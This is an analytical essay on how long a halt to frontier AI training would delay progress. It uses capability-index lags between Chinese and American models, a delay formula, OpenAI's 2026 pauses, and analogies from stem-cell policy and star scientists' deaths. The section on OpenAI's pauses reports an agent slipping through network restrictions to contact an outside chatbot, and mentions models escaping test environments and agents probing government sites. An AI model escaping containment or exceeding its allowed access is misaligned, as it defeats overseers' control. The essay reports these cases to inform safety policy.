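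Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best American one, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate was 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Stanford's 2.7% dates from that previous year, when Bloomberg's average was at least about four times as large.

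Converting these percentages into a delay requires knowing how fast scores rise. When Kimi K3 came out, its Epoch AI score was 3.2% below Claude Fable 5's, and that small gap equals more than four months of progress at the frontier. Percentage gaps also shrink as models approach the top of a test. A model that answers 96% of the questions correctly is only two points behind one that answers 98%, but it makes twice as many mistakes.

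### Why the forward-looking lag matters for a halt

The backward-looking lag doesn't measure how far the leaders have advanced since they passed the follower's present level. If a leader had released a model twenty points better the day before Kimi K3 came out, K3's backward-looking lag would have been the same. A halt freezes the leaders at their current level, so the forward-looking lag is the relevant measure.

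scaling01 worked out both lags for K3 in July 2026. Epoch AI had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 from the benchmark results available. That fell between GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, which gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's own score for K3, 157.3, falls between the same two models.

To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had no score for the model, so scaling01 converted a figure from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with a range of 158 to 166. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year. If that trend continues, Moonshot will reach 161 on 23 December 2026, about 8.6 months (range 7.1 to 10.6) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The same method gives a lag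 of 8.8 months for Z.ai. The trend for the best Chinese models across all companies reaches 161 in March 2027, a lag of 11 months.

The 8.6 months start on 7 April, when Mythos Preview appeared, and K3 came out more than three months later. If every American leader had stopped on the day of K3's release, Moonshot would have needed only about five more months to catch up. The distance left for followers depends a good deal on when in the release cycle a halt begins.

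All these forecasts are linear extrapolations from a handful of models. scaling01 expects the true lags to be longer, because benchmarks don't measure how efficiently a model reasons or how many copies of it a country can run.

### What hides part of the lead

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months represents a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. A seven-month lag was therefore worth 3.5 points in 2023 and is worth about 8 now. A follower still improving at the 2023 rate would need more than twice as long to make up that lag as it did then. Epoch AI also fitted a single break to the best scores, which dated the change to April 2024 and found that progress sped up by about 90%.

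The table below uses Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026 for five models, each the best from China when it came out. Each model's lag is measured from the release dates of the two record-setting American models that scored just above and just below it.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | Backward-looking lag (months) | Points behind the leader that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 to 7.2 | 4.2 |
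| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | 5.2 |

Between November and May the lag fell from about seven months to between five and six, while the gap in points nearly doubled. Measured in months, China seemed to be catching up throughout, but only K3 reduced the gap in points. Mowshowitz made the same observation about K3, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now."

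Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, with six as his median guess, and thought benchmarks overstated its abilities because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher he cites, estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind. Its post-training was closer, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to distillation. If so, a follower could lose ground after the leaders stopped, because it relied on them most for post-training, where it had caught up the most.

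Release dates understate the lead because the leaders tend to hold finished models longer than the followers do. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. At the frontier's usual speed, ECI scores rise by nearly two points in six weeks. scaling01 thinks American companies also spend about a month longer on safety testing than Chinese ones, and suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. Chinese developers tend to release a model as soon as it works.

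A halt on training would freeze those internal models too, and followers would have to match them before they could move the frontier. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these models add to the lead. A single model can also suddenly widen it. On its cyber index, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI warns that the narrowing gap it measured on earlier models does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat that jump.

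### The gap since GPT-6 Astra

Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 8.7 points above Kimi K3, which was still the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's September data. At Moonshot's rate of improvement, K3's successors would need about seven and a half months to reach that score. A strong Chinese release since September would have shortened the delay, as K3 did in July.

Frontier progress has not slowed down. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives a value between 165 and 166 for early September, almost exactly what Astra scored. The line reaches about 169 in early December, with a 90% range of 165 to 175 for the next record.

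Forecasts of the Chinese lag differ. In July, scaling01's trend lines showed Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Artificial Analysis Index in late 2027 but never catching up on the ECI. Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

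Google DeepMind caught up quickly in the autumn. Its best model in Epoch AI's September data was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 157.1, slightly below K3. By late October Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, a gain of about nine points in little more than two months. That put it level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Part of the jump is an artefact, because Google had been releasing small, fast models and may already have had a larger one in training. Even so, a company with Google's compute can evidently go from apparent follower in August to apparent leader in October. For a halt that stopped only OpenAI and Anthropic, the relevant lead was about nine points at the end of the summer and close to zero two months later.

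### From a lead to a delay

A more general version of the earlier calculation for a two-year halt turns these figures into a delay. It needs five quantities:

- *G* is the lead in ECI points when the halt begins, measured from the best halted model to the best developer that continues.
- *u* is the leaders' speed before the halt, in points per month.
- *v* is the follower's speed before the halt, in points per month.
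- *d* is the share of the follower's speed that it owes to the leaders and loses when they stop.
- *H* is the length of the halt in months.

Once the leaders stop, the follower moves at (1 − *d*)*v* and has *G* points to cover:

time to draw level = G ÷ ((1 − d)v)

If the halt ends before then, the frontier has not moved at all and the delay is the whole length of the halt. If the halt lasts longer, the frontier ends up (1 − *d*)*vH* − *G* points above where it stood. Without the halt it would have risen by *uH* points. Dividing the difference by *u* gives the delay in months of progress at the leaders' old speed:

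delay = G/u + (1 − (1 − d)v/u) × H

Take the figures from July 2026 as an illustration. The lead is 161 − 155.5 = 5.5 points, Moonshot's speed is 13.8 ÷ 12 = 1.15 points a month, and the leaders' speed is 1.25, a little above Epoch AI's trend. Suppose the halt lasts 12 months. If the follower owes nothing to the leaders (*d* = 0), it draws level after 4.8 months, and the delay is:

5.5/1.25 + (1 − 1.15/1.25) × 12 = 4.4 + 1.0 ≈ 5.4 months

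If half its speed comes from the leaders (*d* = 0.5), it catches up after 9.6 months, and the delay is 4.4 + 6.5 ≈ 10.9 months, nearly as long as the halt.

The first term, *G*/*u*, is the leaders' head start and does not depend on the length of the halt. The second term grows with each month of the halt, unless the follower is independent and as fast as the leaders were. In that case it is zero, and the delay equals the lead however long the halt lasts. The next table shows the delay in months for halts of different lengths, keeping the 5.5-point lead.

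| Length of halt | Equally fast, independent (v = 1.25, d = 0) | Slightly slower, independent (v = 1.15, d = 0) | Slightly slower, half from leaders (v = 1.15, d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 12 months | 4.4 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| 24 months | 4.4 | 6.3 | 17.4 |
| 60 months | 4.4 | 9.2 | 36.8 |

A three-month halt is too short for any of these followers to catch up, so it delays progress by the full three months. A five-year halt delays progress by anywhere from under five months to about three years, and the size of the initial lead hardly matters. Whether China is five or eight months behind determines the effect of a short halt, but the effect of a long one depends more on *v* and *d*.

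The Future of Life Institute claimed in 2023 that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It was right about that year as measured by the ECI, on which no model from any company passed GPT-4 for almost twelve months. With the July 2026 figures, the claim holds only if at least a fifth of the followers' speed comes from the leaders. The available evidence, mostly about distillation, suggests a share between 15% and 45%, so the claim is probably true now but could easily be false.

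### Changing the lead and the speed

The size of the lead is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3's score and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5's. Within those intervals, the lead could be anywhere from zero to 11 points, but either extreme would require both scores to be off in opposite directions.

The estimate of the follower's speed is less reliable, because it depends on which models mark the start and end of the measurement. From Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3, the Chinese frontier rose by about 1.35 points a month and the American one by 1.47, so China moved at 92% of the American speed. Leaving out K3 and ending two months earlier, at Qwen3.7-Max, lowers that to 65%.

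These are the delays from a 12-month halt with other values, keeping the leaders' speed at 1.25.

| Case | G | v | d = 0 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 figures | 5.5 | 1.15 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Smaller lead | 3.0 | 1.15 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra's lead over Kimi K3 | 8.7 | 1.15 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| Faster follower | 5.5 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| Much slower follower | 5.5 | 0.66 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

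The last row uses Parrack's estimate that a Chinese developer with its present compute would move at a little over half the American speed if it had to lead. This estimate already assumes that the developer does its own research, so only the first column (*d* = 0) applies. Even in that column, a 12-month halt delays the field by 10 months.

The delay is much shorter if the follower is faster. A follower improving by 1.5 points a month would have overtaken the leaders after 22 months even if they had carried on, so a long halt is pointless if an independent follower can move that fast. Moonshot's record doesn't support such a speed, but a follower that took over much of the leaders' idle compute might reach it for a while.

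For a year-long halt, each extra point of lead adds 0.8 months to the delay, and each 0.1 increase in *d* adds 1.1 months. Moving *d* from the low end of its plausible range to the high end therefore adds about as much delay as four extra points of lead.

The same formula applies to a halt by one company. If its nearest rival is one point behind and improving at the same rate, the delay is 0.8 months, however long the halt lasts.

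### What the formula leaves out

Several things that would happen in a real halt are missing, and they don't all push in the same direction.

- **Copying during the catch-up.** If followers lost the leaders' help only after drawing level, the delay in the example with *d* = 0.5 would be 8.7 months instead of 10.9.
- **Several followers.** The formula follows one developer, but the frontier belongs to whichever is ahead. Z.ai had been improving by 16.2 points a year, faster than Moonshot. If Z.ai kept that up and owed nothing to the leaders, the delay in the example would fall from 5.4 months to 3.4.
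- **Changes in the followers' speed.** Chips, staff and customers that left the halted companies would raise *v*. A fall in investment, or tighter controls on chips, would lower it.
- **Changes in the leaders' speed.** The formula compares the halt with leaders who carry on at 1.25 points a month. If their own models are speeding up their research, a halt prevents more progress than that.
- **Unreleased models.** If the leaders had an internal model three points better than anything public, the delay would be 2.4 months longer, as long as the halt was long enough for followers to reach it.
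- **The restart.** A compute overhang could recover some of the delay once the halt ended. The halted companies would also have whatever ideas their researchers had worked out on paper, and could copy a follower that had overtaken them.
- **Uneven ability.** One score stands in for every skill. A follower could draw level on the ECI and still be months behind at cyber work or at long research tasks, and the frontier in those skills would stay frozen for longer.

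## What happened when leaders of a field stopped

The delay formula depends on how fast followers move after the leaders stop, and nobody has observed this in AI for more than a few weeks. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier training in the summer and autumn of 2026. Biology has longer cases. In 2001 the US government restricted its funding of human embryonic stem cell research while other countries carried on, and economists have studied what happens to scientific fields when their most prominent researchers die.

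### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It does not give dates for the two-week pause.

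The stop was partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and some work on the new Astra model went on because it already met the stricter security rules. But on 18 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold. On 7 August the company had also paused internal work that fell short of the new rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The two weeks were therefore the strictest part of a slowdown that lasted at least six weeks.

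The second pause is easier to date. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the cause was an agent in a training task that found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours.

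OpenAI may have stopped most of its other work later than 20 September. It wrote that it halted the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates that decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. If that date is right, the full stop lasted about six days instead of eleven.

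OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its paid service for developers running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. It also held its annual developer conference on 29 September. It did not restart the training run in which the agent had escaped, and planned a new one with more alignment training. It therefore lost any progress from that run, as well as the time spent waiting.

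### What rivals did, and whether the pauses caused a delay

Anthropic did not join the August pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic may also have slowed down a little. After some of its models escaped from external testing environments, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. The newspaper gives no dates and does not explain what counted as non-essential.

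Rivals kept releasing models. Google DeepMind's rise to the frontier that autumn overlapped with OpenAI's second pause, but this is weak evidence of the pause's effect, because Google must have done much of the work before OpenAI stopped. OpenAI released Astra between its two pauses and was still among the leaders in November.

Any delay was too small to measure. The frontier usually advances about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a complete two-week stop would have set it back about half a point even if all progress had depended on OpenAI, and eleven more days would have added slightly less than that. The uncertainty range for a single model's score is several points wide, so a half-point delay would have made little visible difference to Astra's score. OpenAI says its new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

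The safeguards that came out of the pauses could slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it watches. If all of the company's research compute went to monitored activity and its monitoring, about 83% (1 ÷ 1.2) would be left for research. Under Parrack's square-root rule, research would then be about 9% slower, a loss of roughly a month every year. The actual slowdown is smaller because much of the compute goes to other work, but it continues for as long as the monitoring does.

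### Why short pauses say little about long ones

A two-week halt is too short for a follower several months behind to catch up, so it cannot show how followers would perform if they had to lead.

A company can also recover much of the time lost in a short pause. Its researchers can keep analysing old results and preparing new experiments to run as soon as the chips are free. This works for a few weeks, but in a two-year halt they would run out of results to analyse, and many of their plans would rest on untested guesses.

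The pauses did not cause chips and staff to move elsewhere, as a long halt might. People expected OpenAI to resume, so its employees, customers and investors had little reason to leave. OpenAI also kept using its chips, so rivals could not rent that capacity. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

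### American limits on stem cell research

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any kind of tissue. James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first grew them in the laboratory in 1998. They used private money because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on embryonic stem cell lines (colonies that keep multiplying in the laboratory), but only those that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

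Embryonic stem cell research was less concentrated than frontier AI is now. The United States had made the founding discovery and had the world's largest public funder of medical research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). But the NIH's first list of stem cell lines eligible for federal funding had 64 entries from ten laboratories, and about two thirds of the lines were outside the United States. Only about 20 became available to researchers. Britain moved the other way in 2001 by widening the purposes for which its scientists could use embryos.

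Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how the policy affected American research. They used citations to a set of founding papers to measure how much scientists built on them. They compared these with papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that biologists also discovered in the late 1990s and that the policy did not affect. For each set, they looked at how American research building on it changed after 2001, relative to research elsewhere. The RNA interference papers give a rough idea of what American scientists would have done in a promising new field without the restriction.

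American output in stem cell research fell 35% to 40% short of the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterward. Researchers at elite American universities and Americans who worked with partners abroad drove the recovery.

Elite universities had an advantage because any laboratory that worked on new stem cell lines had to keep that work apart from everything the federal government paid for. This could mean buying a second set of equipment, which many less wealthy institutions could not afford. Douglas Melton's group at Harvard created 17 new lines with private money and published them in 2004, then shared them with other scientists. In November 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, but that money came too late to explain the first part of the recovery.

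This is evidence that restricting a leader reduces its output quickly, even when the restriction leaves several ways around it. It is much weaker evidence about the whole field, because Furman and colleagues measured American work relative to foreign work. The American shortfall would look bigger if foreign scientists sped up to fill the gap, and smaller if they slowed down because they had less American work to build on.

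If American scientists would otherwise have done 40% of the world's stem cell research (an invented figure), a shortfall of 35% to 40% in their output would have cut the world total by 14% to 16%, provided that nobody else changed pace. A strict US-wide halt on frontier AI training would remove the entire American share of that work, which is larger.

The first apparent successor to the American leaders was Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University, who reported in 2004 and 2005 that he had made stem cells from cloned human embryos. The results would have put South Korea in the lead, but investigators found that he had fabricated them, and the journal *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006.

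The most important advance of those years came from Japan. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic ones without using embryos. Yamanaka's group did the same with human cells in 2007, and Thomson's group in Wisconsin published a similar result at the same time. Objections to using embryos made this method attractive everywhere, so the American funding rules don't fully explain its development. Still, it is an example of researchers looking for another way to the same goal, as Leicht expects them to do during an AI pause. Japan, a follower in the field, took five years to find this one, and a team in the United States, where the restrictions applied, found it at almost the same time.

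Bush's policy resembles a halt that covers some kinds of training and exempts others. The restricted scientists did much of the catching up themselves, by finding other money or foreign partners. An American AI company under a halt might also try to work through a foreign partner, although a government serious about the halt would probably forbid it. The parallel is poor on funding, because American AI leaders are privately funded. A government could not slow them by withdrawing grants and would have to restrict the work itself.

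### When a star scientist dies

The studies by Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, and his co-authors have a cleaner design, because whether a field loses a leading scientist to an early death has little to do with how promising its research is. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent academic life scientists who died early and unexpectedly, and compared them with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived.

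After a star scientist died, the co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. Azoulay and colleagues weighted each article by its journal's standing, so the fall reflects quality as well as quantity. Working on similar ideas to the star's mattered more than working in the same place. The co-authors could still read everything the star had published, so they had apparently lost something that was not in the papers, such as advice or new ideas. AI followers would lose something similar if the leaders stopped producing new methods but the old ones stayed available.

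Copying the leaders is estimated to account for a much larger share of followers' speed, perhaps 15% to 45%. The comparison is loose because AI followers can train on data generated by the leaders' models, and a star scientist's co-authors have no equivalent.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to the fields of 452 star scientists who died while still active. They used PubMed's similarity measure to find articles related to each star's own, treated those articles as a small subfield, and compared it with the subfields of similar stars who were still alive.

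Articles by the star's collaborators fell sharply. Articles by people who had never worked with the star rose by about 8%, and within about five years this increase had offset the collaborators' decline. Many of these authors came from outside the subfield. They drew on different earlier research, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still active. Fewer outsiders entered when the leader's collaborators had influence over journals and grants, or when the subfield was intellectually close-knit. Their study is probably the best evidence from outside AI for the view that others take the leaders' place. A field can lose its most productive person and end up with as much good research as before, partly because that person had been keeping others out.

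Something similar could happen in AI. Investors hesitate to fund a start-up that has to compete with OpenAI, and ambitious researchers tend to join the leaders instead of testing unfashionable ideas elsewhere. If the leaders stopped, investors might fund more start-ups and more researchers might test those ideas.

The size of the effect depends heavily on concentration. An 8% rise among outsiders can make up for a steep fall among collaborators only if outsiders already write most of the articles. Suppose that leaders who do a fraction *c* of a field's work stop completely, and everyone else does 8% more. The field breaks even when:

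0.08 × (1 − c) = c, so c ≈ 0.07

An increase of that size would replace leaders who did about 7% of the work. OpenAI has 28% of the compute used by the five largest American developers. If output were proportional to compute, the other four would have to produce about 40% more to replace it. A US-wide halt would remove all five, and the remaining developers would have to increase their output many times over.

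Most proposed AI halts also differ from a scientist's death because they are temporary. An outsider who enters a dead star scientist's field knows that the star won't come back. A company considering spending billions to replace Anthropic would have to consider that Anthropic might return in a year with its staff and cash, so a temporary halt should attract fewer newcomers than a permanent one.

### Speed, equipment and secrecy

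The stem cell shortfall was concentrated in about two years, and outsiders took about five years to make up for the death of a star scientist. Scientists in both cases had to win grants, set up experiments and wait for journals. AI developers move faster. SpaceX handed over a huge data centre in two months, and Meta went from a failed model to one close to the record in about a year. A gap in AI would therefore probably fill sooner than one in biology. But a year also matters more in AI. At 14 points a year, two years of lost progress would be about 28 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, Kimi K3 was about five points behind the leader when it came out.

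A biologist needs a laboratory and a grant to enter a new subfield, and thousands of people have both. Judging by Barnett's list of innovations, inventing AI methods can be almost as cheap, but testing them at the frontier takes clusters that cost billions of dollars. The newcomers who could take over from halted AI leaders are therefore mostly companies that are already large. Outsiders like those who revived the star scientists' fields could supply ideas, but a few rich companies or governments would have to turn those ideas into frontier models.

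Secrecy affects how much a halt would slow AI progress in two opposing ways. Stem cell researchers published their methods and shared their cell lines, and star scientists who died left papers that any outsider could use. The leading AI companies hide their newest methods, so developers who carried on would have to rediscover some of what the halted companies already knew. This would make a halt set the field back more than a star's death or a funding limit does. But followers in AI have also been learning less from the leaders than biologists learn from a star, so they would lose less when new work stopped. They can also make up for some of the missing papers by querying the leaders' models, an option biologists don't have when a colleague dies.
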